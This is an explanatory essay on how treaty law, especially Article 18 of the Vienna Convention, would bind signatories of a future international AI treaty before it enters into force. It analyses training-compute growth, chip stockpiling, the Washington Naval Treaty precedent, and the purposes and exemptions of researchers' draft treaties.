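# What signatories of a future international AI treaty would owe before it enters into force

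## What signing a treaty does, and what an AI treaty might limit

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. A state usually signs a treaty well before it is bound by it. After signing, its government seeks any approval its constitution requires and then commits the state by ratifying the treaty. The treaty takes effect, or "enters into force", only when enough states have ratified it, which can be months or years after signing. This gap could matter a great deal for a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), because a signatory could use it to train the systems or buy the chips that the treaty will restrict.

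The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets general rules for how states make, interpret and end treaties. Two of its articles cover the period before a treaty enters into force. Article 18 puts a limited duty on signatories, and Article 25 allows states to apply a treaty early if they agree to. No treaty limiting the most advanced AI exists, no government appears to be negotiating one, and the legal literature does not yet seem to apply Article 18 to AI. What a signatory of such a treaty would owe must therefore be inferred from general treaty law.

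### From negotiation to entry into force

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI illustrates the steps. The Council, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, spent two years negotiating the treaty with the EU and 11 non-member states, as TRT World reported in *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Ministers adopted the text in May 2024. Adoption settles a treaty's wording but does not commit anyone to it. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the ten that signed that day. By signing, a state endorses the text and signals that it intends to ratify it, though it keeps the right not to.

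Ratification follows signing and can be slow. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, which was twenty months after the EU signed it. North Macedonia signed a week before the EU ratified, and its government still had to analyze the convention and bring national law into line with it, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Under its final clauses, the convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it.

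States keep signature and consent apart mainly because the people who negotiate treaties often lack the power to approve them. When Costa Rica signed the Vienna Convention, it stated that its constitution allows no form of consent without ratification by the Legislative Assembly. Guatemala treats any signature by its representative as provisional until the government confirms it. Both statements appear in the Dutch government's treaty database, in its entry for the *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*. Approval does not always follow signature. The United States was the first country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but three years later its Senate refused to approve ratification. States can also agree that signature alone will bind them, but they usually do so only for agreements that need no vote or new law at home.

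A treaty can take many years to enter into force. States adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, and it entered into force in 1994. The test-ban treaty has 183 signatory or contracting states and is still not in force.

### The duty in the gap

Under Article 18, a state must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty" in two situations. Paragraph (a) covers a state that has signed but not yet ratified. Its duty lasts until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Paragraph (b) covers a state that has ratified and is waiting for others to do so. Its duty lasts only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed", and the Convention does not specify how many years would count as undue delay.

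The object and purpose of a treaty is, roughly, what the treaty is for. A signatory has to protect it but need not comply with the treaty's individual provisions, which do not bind it yet. In *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, Rydberg (2024) calls the threshold for defeating a treaty's object and purpose high, but admits that its exact height is unclear, because the word "defeat" appears nowhere else in the Convention and the drafters left only a few examples. In one of them, from the British jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, a state signs a treaty that hands a territory to its neighbor, but before ratifying, it disposes of all the public property there that would have passed to the neighbor. The treaty can still enter into force, and the neighbor will still get the land, but it will have lost much of what it bargained for. It would be much harder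 to describe the sale of a single warehouse as defeating the treaty.

A signatory can also end its duty under paragraph (a) at any time, with very few legal consequences. In 2002 the United States sent a note to the UN Secretary-General, the depositary of the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. In the note, the United States said it did not intend to become a party to the treaty and therefore had no legal obligations from its signature. Sudan sent a similar note about the Rome Statute in 2008, and the United States sent one about the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019.

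Vaguer signals leave doubt. After the Senate vote on the test-ban treaty, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to several other signatories, including China and Russia. The United States had no intention of ratifying, but Albright assured them that it would go on acting in line with its obligations as a signatory. It also stayed in the commission preparing for the treaty's entry into force. Rydberg doubts that any of this ended the duty, and argues that a state has to announce its intention publicly and with some formality. Breaking the duty does not count as an announcement. (The French delegation at the conference that negotiated the Vienna Convention suggested that defeating a treaty was the most obvious way of showing that one did not want to join it. Critics pointed out that this would leave Article 18 with nothing to do.)

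Under Article 25, states may apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or if they have "in some other manner so agreed". Lawyers call this provisional application. The provisions the states choose then bind them as treaty obligations, and a state that breaks one incurs responsibility as it would for any other breach. States have applied the central prohibitions of some arms control treaties this way. Unless the states agree otherwise, one of them can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Article 18 still applies, so a state that applies three articles early must also avoid defeating the treaty as a whole. Colombia and Costa Rica have entered reservations to Article 25 because their constitutions do not permit provisional application.

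### Which AI powers the rule binds

China acceded to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1997, with a reservation to Article 66, on the settlement of disputes, but none to Article 18. The United States, which has the most at stake in an AI treaty, signed the convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are parties, but France and India are not.

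Most lawyers regard Article 18 as a rule of customary international law, so this patchwork matters less than it might seem. Such a rule forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law, and it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty that contains it. According to Rydberg, the duty therefore binds every state except persistent objectors, which openly and consistently opposed the rule while it was forming. The United States would struggle to claim that status. Albright wrote of its "obligations as a signatory under international law", and the 2002 note would have been pointless if signing had created no obligations. An official of the administration that sent the note described that step as consistent with the Vienna Convention.

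For an AI treaty between the United States and China, the duty would rest on customary international law alone, because the Vienna Convention binds only its parties and the United States is not one. Custom also matters for the EU, because the Convention covers treaties between states, and its companion, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties Between States and International Organizations*, opened for signature in 1986 but is still not in force.

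### Training runs, chips and releases

A treaty on advanced AI could limit many things, but three come up repeatedly, including in researchers' draft treaties.

The most direct target is the training run, the long computation that produces a model. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, which engineers call parameters. During training, computers feed the model text and other data in small pieces called tokens and adjust the parameters so that its predictions improve. Engineers measure the size of the whole process in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are individual steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is

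training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, all of them in use at every step, and 17 trillion tokens of training data would need about 10^26 FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53 already uses that figure, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites this definition and uses the same threshold to sort countries. Outside estimates of training compute suggest that, as of July 2026, no developer headquartered in any of the twenty jurisdictions had crossed it, including Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. The companies at the frontier are mostly American or Chinese, so a ceiling on training would constrain little unless both of those governments accepted it.

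A treaty could also limit the chips used for training. Analysts often measure computing capacity, or "compute", in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an H100, a data-center chip made by the American company NVIDIA. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is a little over three months on 30,000 chips or about a month on 100,000. Chips appeal to treaty drafters because the size of a stock determines how quickly its owner could carry out a forbidden run, and because chips are easier to count than operations. But a chip limit raises a problem for the period before entry into force, because chips bought then, unlike a training run completed then, are still there when the treaty starts to bind.

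Finally, a treaty might limit the release of models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers and lets customers use it over the internet can later withdraw the model or change its safeguards. If the company instead publishes the model's parameters, which is called an open-weight release, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run the model, and no government can recall those copies. A treaty might therefore ban open-weight releases above some level of capability, or require tests before either kind of release.

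These limits overlap, and a drafter could combine them. They differ in what a signatory could do before the treaty binds it and in how much of that anyone could undo afterwards.

### Where AI diplomacy stood in late November 2026

Governments made many statements about AI in the autumn of 2026, and leaders signed some of them. Article 18 applies only to treaties, so signing another kind of document does not trigger it.

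In September, alongside the UN General Assembly, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, they want companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review. They want governments to build common standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also ask the UN to consider a body, loosely modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, but not those of the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea or the United Kingdom. Of the year's diplomatic initiatives, this one comes closest to a program for a frontier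 AI treaty. But states do not ratify an appeal, and it does not enter into force, so there is no interim period in which Article 18 would apply.

The two absent powers made their own arrangement a few days later. After a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had explained which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

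The fact sheet is one government's account of what happened, and nothing in it suggests that the two states meant to create legal obligations. A document can be binding whatever it is called. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement. But even if the September arrangement were binding, Article 18 would matter little unless the arrangement required ratification before taking effect.

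The November understanding is even less formal. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Oral agreements can bind states, but the Vienna Convention covers only written ones, and there was no text to sign or ratify.

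Of these instruments, only the Council of Europe's convention triggers Article 18. The Dutch government's treaty database, in its entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, showed 21 signatories in October 2026: the EU and twenty states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, and the convention was not in force. The twenty states owe a signatory's duty under Article 18(a), the EU owes the duty under Article 18(b), and China, which has not signed, owes neither.

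The United States has probably not ended its obligations as a signatory. It signed the convention in September 2024, under President Biden. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump declared his country opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but the remark, as VOA reported it, does not mention the convention, and the database records no renunciation. President George W. Bush's administration was far more specific about the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. It said the United States would not participate, and commentators still pressed it to send a formal notice.

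So the United States very likely has an Article 18 duty toward an AI treaty today, though the duty is easy to meet. The convention sets out principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, requires transparency and oversight, and gives governments wide latitude in how to carry these out. It does not limit training compute, chip stocks or model releases. An American company could start the largest training run in history tomorrow, and the run's size alone would not defeat the convention's object and purpose.

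## How far AI could move between signature and entry into force

The closest precedents for a treaty limiting frontier AI come from arms control, where the gap between signature and entry into force has ranged from about four months to more than four years. The last column of the table shows how much the largest AI training run would grow over each gap at a continued rate of fivefold a year, with the range for fourfold to sixfold growth in brackets.

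| Treaty | Signed | In force | Gap (months) | Growth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I agreements (US and Soviet missiles and missile defenses) | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | 4 | 1.8× (1.6–1.9) |
| INF Treaty (US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles) | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 6 | 2.2× (2.0–2.4) |
| New START (US and Russian nuclear weapons) | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 10 | 3.8× (3.2–4.4) |
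| Washington Naval Treaty (warships of five powers) | 6 February 1922 | 17 August 1923 | 18 | 12× (8–15) |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 20 | 15× (10–20) |
| START I (US and Soviet nuclear weapons) | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 40 | 220× (100–400) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 51 | 1,000× (380–2,200) |

Treaties between two states have usually entered into force faster. For the INF Treaty, domestic approval took up nearly all the time between signature and entry into force. According to the US Department of Defense, the Senate approved the treaty on 27 May 1988, five days before it entered into force. START I took longer because the Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing it, and four successor states had to settle who would take over its obligations. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications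 before it could enter into force.

An AI treaty between the United States and China alone might therefore belong near the top of the table, and one open to every state near the bottom. But the table includes only treaties that entered into force. The test-ban treaty still has not done so after thirty years, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which needs just five ratifications, was not in force two years after it opened for signature.

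### What the growth rates imply

The fivefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research organization updated on 5 November. *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, which is about fivefold growth a year. At that rate, the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 5^(m/12) over m months. Over the ten months between New START's signature and its entry into force, that factor would be 5^(10/12), or about 3.8.

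Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year. That uncertainty matters little over a few months, but it compounds. Over the time between the Chemical Weapons Convention's signature and entry into force, the high estimate grows to nearly six times the low one. The bottom two rows are best read as a warning about long gaps, not as forecasts, because a thousandfold increase would require chips and power that nobody has arranged to supply.

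There is also reason to doubt that the trend will hold. In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a year earlier. Either developers have since completed larger runs without disclosing enough for outsiders to measure them, or growth in the size of the largest runs has slowed.

Growth could slow further if training runs stop getting longer. According to Epoch AI, frontier developers have lengthened training by about 1.4 times a year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in scale. Runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029. If training time stopped growing and nothing replaced it, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. The largest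 run would then grow about 8-fold over a 20-month gap instead of 15-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, and Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

These rates make it hard to choose a threshold during negotiations. Suppose the drafters set a ceiling at ten times the size of the largest run at the time of signature, intending to leave existing work alone and stop only what comes much later. At fivefold annual growth, developers would pass the ceiling in about 17 months. If the treaty took as long to enter into force as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, it would prohibit runs that leading companies were already doing.

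A low ceiling on training compute can instead become too permissive, because better methods let developers get more out of the same compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress toward AI far smarter than people at every cognitive task. They acknowledge that models trained at their ceiling will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

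The size of this effect depends on how fast methods improve, and estimates vary widely. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After 20 months, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took about 6 × 10^24 at signature. Scher and colleagues attribute about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that would be too large to train under their ceiling. After those 20 months, a model as capable as R1 could be trained without exceeding the same ceiling.

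Capability scores also suggest that AI could advance a lot between signature and entry into force. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model. At the faster rate, the best score would rise about 12 points during a ten-month gap, which would take two years at the older rate.

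The pace may have picked up again since then. Globaia relays an estimate from METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the American developer Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI helping researchers and rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause. If that is right, a treaty body that tracked only FLOP would miss much of the acceleration.

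### A large run takes weeks

A signatory would not need any of this growth to finish a large run before a treaty bound it. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H100 chips, each rated at about 990 trillion operations a second, would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.40) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Four such runs would fit back to back in the SALT I gap. A cluster of 100,000 chips is also no longer exceptional. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. On the same assumptions, it could perform 10^26 operations in two days and match the compute used to train Grok 4 in ten days. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would take a little over three months, still less than the SALT I gap.

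Those last figures optimistically assume that the owner devotes the whole site to one job and keeps 1.5 million chips as efficient as 100,000, which would be a difficult engineering task. A developer also needs time for experiments before the main run and testing afterwards. A nine-month run, the longest that makes economic sense, would fit into New START's gap but not the INF Treaty's. But a developer that had finished preparing by signature could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within any gap in the table, even if it took several times longer than calculated.

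### Why a coming limit can cause a rush

A government that expects a limit has reasons to build before the limit takes effect, the simplest being that it may get to keep what it builds. A ban on training runs does not by itself ban the use of models already trained, and a treaty may exempt older models and chips outright.

Stockpiling chips early can also help a state in the negotiations. If the treaty allocates chips in proportion to existing stocks, every chip bought before the count raises the buyer's share. Even without such a rule, a state with more to give up can ask for more in return. This motive is strongest before signature, while the terms are still open, but it can last until entry into force if the parties have left quotas or baselines to be settled later.

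Chips bought before the treaty enters into force may escape its rules. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips through the supply chain, which is practical because few companies make them. Existing chips are harder to find, so they would use a combination of intelligence agencies, mandatory reporting, power-consumption data, inspections and whistleblowers. If tracking begins only when the treaty enters into force, any chips sold between signature and that date will also have to be found this way.

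The stock of AI chips added between signature and entry into force would be large even if nobody rushed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total AI computing power grows at about the same rate, it doubles every nine months. If a treaty took ten months to enter into force, as New START did, about half of that total would by then come from chips sold after signature. After 20 months, the share would be nearly four-fifths.

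### The battleship *Mutsu*

The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 shows how much a single finished weapon can benefit its owner and disadvantage other countries. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the negotiations on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for at least ten years and scrap those under construction. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) sets out the plan ship by ship. The United States would give up 15 new ships, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Japan would give up seven, including the battleship *Mutsu*, and keep the older *Settsu*.

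The American plan described the *Mutsu* as launched, which put it among the unfinished ships. But the Japanese navy had commissioned it on 24 October, 19 days before Hughes spoke, according to Old Tokyo. Japanese newspapers objected on this ground, according to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the overall ratio of 5:5:3 for the American, British and Japanese fleets. But he pleaded to keep the *Mutsu* because people in Japan felt so strongly about it, a reporter in Washington wrote in Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*.

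Hughes warned that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the other two powers would "have to build", according to Navy General Board. Over the next two days he, Kato and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, worked out what the two countries would build. Their bargain went into the final text, published by His Majesty's Stationery Office as *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up the *Settsu*. The United States could finish two ships that Hughes had offered to scrap, and would dispose of two old ones in exchange. Britain could build two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons each, and would dispose of four old ones when the new ships were complete.

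In May 1922 Austen Chamberlain, answering for the British government in the House of Commons, confirmed that Britain had originally been ready to build no new ships. He said that keeping the *Mutsu* gave Japan two ships of the latest design, so the United States insisted on two more of its own, and Britain then had "no alternative" but to build two to preserve the ratio (Hansard, 1922). The member who had asked the question wanted to postpone the British ships. Each would cost £127,040 that financial year, and he expected a much larger bill to follow.

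Total tonnage is a poor guide to what the concession cost. The American allowance rose from 500,650 to 525,850 tons, while the British one fell from 580,450 to 558,950, because four old ships outweighed two new ones. Yet the British fleet gained in quality. Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report as New Zealand's delegate, noted that Britain would end up with the three largest and most powerful warships in the world, two of them the new ones. (A limit on the number of AI chips would have the same weakness, and for this reason analysts count in H100-equivalents.)

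The *Mutsu* is better evidence for the value of having a finished ship than for a deliberate race to finish one. Battleships took years to build, and Japan had begun this one long before anyone called the conference. Britain is a clearer example of ordering ships to bargain with. Navy General Board reports a consensus among historians that the government formalized orders for four huge ships a few weeks before the conference purely as bargaining counters. The Treasury had no intention of paying for them, but the negotiators counted all four among the ships Britain was giving up.

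Hughes had helped to encourage such tactics by measuring each navy partly by the work already done on its unfinished ships, a method to which Japan objected. In the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), he insisted that American construction to date was "manifestly a part of her naval strength". He had a point, since the United States could hardly ignore $330 million worth of steel. But any rule that credits work in progress also gives states a reason to start work.

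All of this happened before signature. Signing greatly weakened the incentive to build more capital ships, because the treaty named the ships that the United States, Britain and Japan could keep and required them to dispose of nearly all the others. Apart from two new ships that the treaty allowed Britain, any battleship those three powers began in the 18 months between signature and entry into force would have had to be scrapped once the treaty took effect. However, the treaty's ban on transferring warships to foreign navies did not apply until it entered into force, and the conference documents published by the US Naval War College (1921) include a separate resolution on selling ships before ratification. An AI treaty could list data centers by name, but chips are interchangeable and easy to move, so it would probably also need a cut-off date.

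### What would hold a rush back

Rushing to build AI before the treaty enters into force is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training is growing by a factor of 3.5 each year, so on trend the largest run would cost about eight times as much at the end of a 20-month gap as at the beginning. A state would waste that money if the treaty then made it shut down what it had built. Such losses can be large, as when the United States offered to scrap 15 ships in 1921.

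A large construction program may also cause the treaty to fail, because other signatories could see it and start their own, or decide not to ratify. Hughes recognized that "what one may do another may demand the opportunity to rival." A government that wants the limits to take effect therefore has good reason to wait. But a government that doubts whether the others will ratify has reason to build as insurance, and to outsiders this looks the same as an attempt to get ahead.

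Construction time also limits how far AI could move. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so of the gaps in the table, only those for START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention would be long enough to build one from scratch. Sites already under construction matter more. Meta's Hyperion, for example, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If states signed a treaty at the end of November 2026, Hyperion on its current schedule would still be unfinished after a ten-month gap but complete after a 20-month one.

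Governments also could not easily speed up the whole industry. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that accelerating chip production much further would require dramatic economic changes. Leading developers have been able to expand faster than the industry because they started with a small share of its chips. As that share rises, their growth will depend more on how many chips the world can make.

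These constraints limit building much more than training. Epoch AI also finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier development. A developer with government backing could rent or take over some of those chips, or move its own from serving customers to training, far sooner than it could build a new data center. This would lose it business, but it would need no new chips or power lines, and satellite images would show little of it. In a gap of four to ten months, a rush would most likely be a large training run on existing chips. A rush to build new capacity becomes a serious worry only if ratification takes years.

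## Finding the object and purpose of an AI treaty in its text

Whether a large training run on existing chips would breach a signatory's duty depends on what the treaty is for. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention protects a treaty's "object and purpose", a phrase that appears in several of the Convention's articles but is never defined. Lawyers usually treat "object" and "purpose" as one idea and look for it in the treaty's text.

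The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, explained how to identify a treaty's object and purpose in its 2011 guide to reservations. (A reservation is a statement by which a state joining a treaty excludes or changes part of it, and it may not be incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.) The Commission advised reading the treaty's terms in good faith and in context, especially the title and preamble. A lawyer may also consult the negotiating record and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty.

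A treaty's title gives its subject and often suggests how much the states meant to achieve. The preamble, the opening statements, explains why the states made the treaty but imposes no obligations of its own. A lawyer then compares the title and preamble with the central obligations, those without which the rest of the treaty would be pointless.

A treaty's text sometimes states two purposes. The preamble to the 1946 whaling convention lists both conserving whales and developing the whaling industry. In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice held that the convention's members could emphasize one aim or the other but could not alter the convention's object and purpose. An AI treaty could easily raise the same problem, because drafters tend to promise both to preserve AI's benefits and to limit its dangers.

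### A halt, a ceiling, a trigger and a set of principles

The most detailed treaty draft written by researchers is the one that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. In its preamble, the parties declare their alarm that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would lead to the deaths of all people. Article I, headed "Primary Purpose", forbids them to develop or deploy ASI. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it, they must also avoid activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement".

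Later articles set numerical limits. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the prohibited level, so an owner of unmonitored chips would find it hard to train anything illegal. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would exceed the 10^24 limit in about seven hours.

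*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft treaty's preamble, first article and thresholds are almost the same as those of Scher and colleagues. But it would set up an international agency with a council of 15 member states, whereas Scher and colleagues would initially give control to the United States and China.

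An older draft relies more heavily on a numerical ceiling. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". Its parties would ban the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. They would also ban human-level AI, however little compute it needed. According to the preamble, no one should create such AI until the international community is confident of controlling it.

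A treaty could instead let development continue and provide for a pause if something goes wrong. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Scholefield and colleagues for a conditional AI safety treaty. The treaty would put development above a compute threshold under strict oversight, and auditors could halt work they judged too dangerous.

The full title of the Council of Europe's convention identifies its concerns as human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets no limits on training, chips or releases.

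| Text | Purpose in one sentence | Conduct before ratification that the purpose could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues; If Anyone Builds It | Halt progress toward superintelligence until people can build it safely. | Large training runs, hidden chip stocks and research into better training methods |
| Miotti | Keep AI above a compute ceiling out of everyone's hands until the world can control it. | Runs above the ceiling, and especially releases that nobody can reverse |
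| Conditional treaty | Let frontier development continue under audit, and pause it if the risks become unacceptable. | Little before the trigger, except acts that would make a later pause impossible |
| Council of Europe convention | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. | Seriously abusive uses of AI, whatever the model's size |

The halt's object and purpose covers the widest range of conduct, partly because of a line in the preamble of both MIRI texts, in which the parties recognize that the treaty's stability depends on their ability to verify one another's compliance. A signatory that hid chips before ratifying would work against verification even if it trained no models.

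Under a conditional treaty, by contrast, a signatory that continues frontier development does what everyone expected. It could still undermine the treaty by publishing the parameters of a model likely to trigger a pause, because no auditor could then enforce the pause.

### Why the ceiling is not the purpose

Keeping training below 10^24 FLOP is probably not the purpose of a treaty that sets that ceiling, because the drafters made the number easy to change. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change it immediately in an emergency. The change would last thirty days unless the governing council, initially made up of the United States and China, extended it. Changing the purpose of an article would require a formal amendment. Miotti's draft provides for a review of the thresholds at least once a year, and its text describes them as "imperfect proxies".

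A signatory could argue in its defense that if the compute threshold is only a proxy for danger, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP before the treaty enters into force does not obviously harm what the treaty protects. The same reasoning can also count against a signatory, since a run of half the permitted size might defeat the treaty's purpose if new methods made the resulting model far more capable than the drafters had expected.

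Scher and colleagues partly close this gap between the numerical limits and the treaty's purpose by providing that unauthorized development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption would not bind a signatory before entry into force, and the body that grants authorizations would not exist yet. But the presumption would still be good evidence that the states saw large runs as what they had agreed to prevent.

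How much training a compute ceiling covers also depends on how drafters count operations. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers now do much of their training at lower precision. His ceiling, read literally, might not count most of the operations in a modern training run. Scher and colleagues either convert operations to a 16-bit equivalent or count them all in the format used, whichever gives the higher figure.

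### What states could keep

A treaty's exemptions are also evidence of its purpose, and the most important one in the MIRI texts is in the definition of post-training. The term ordinarily means further training after a model's main run, but Article II of both texts also includes any training of a model created before the treaty entered into force. Article IV limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling for new models.

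This grandfathers the models themselves. A developer could go on running a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and selling access to it. It could also train the model further, but a single run could use no more than a thousandth of the original compute. If Anyone Builds It explains the reasoning in its notes. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many had published the parameters. Governments cannot realistically stop people from using those models, but they can stop large modifications. (This does not explain why the exemption also covers models that companies keep on their own servers.)

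Because the definition depends on the date of entry into force, a model finished between signature and that date counts as an old one. A developer that completed a run of 10^26 FLOP the day before entry into force would own a model trained with a hundred times more compute than anyone could lawfully use the day after. Competitors might not catch up for many years, because the treaty would have no end date and would restrict research into better methods. The developer would also want to finish most of the post-training before entry into force, since the lower ceiling would apply to it afterwards.

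Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, but the draft concentrates on training.

The wording leaves two more loopholes. First, it is unclear when a developer has "created" a model. A developer whose run is half finished when the treaty enters into force would have to stop, but no provision requires it to delete the half-trained model, which may still be useful. Second, the ceiling applies to each post-training run, and neither text specifies whether successive runs on one model are added together. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors could refuse to approve a suspicious series of runs. *If Anyone Builds It* treats thirty days of silence from the agency as approval, though the agency can extend the deadline.

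Chips bought between signing and entry into force would also keep much of their value. Owners would have to declare large clusters within 120 days of entry into force, but could keep them and use them for permitted work. Scher and colleagues do not cap the number of chips a country may hold, but they let the governing council limit annual global production, which is another reason to buy early.

Miotti's draft, by contrast, exempts nothing. It bans possession and use as well as development, so even a model finished the day before entry into force would become illegal. That removes most of the reward for rushing to finish models, but nobody could fully enforce the ban against models already on thousands of private computers.

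A signatory to one of the MIRI texts could argue from the exemption that the parties expected large models to exist on the treaty's first day and chose to tolerate them, so adding another cannot defeat the treaty's purpose. The other states could fairly answer that the treaty aims to stop progress toward superintelligence, and that the notes base the exemption on the difficulty of recalling published models, not on any view that new ones would be harmless. The signatory's argument would be considerably stronger if the final text had the exemption without the notes.

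### Ratification and entry into force

A treaty's final clauses are its closing provisions on signature, ratification, entry into force, amendment and withdrawal. Miotti's proposed treaty includes nearly all of these. States sign and then ratify, and the treaty enters into force 60 days after the second state ratifies.

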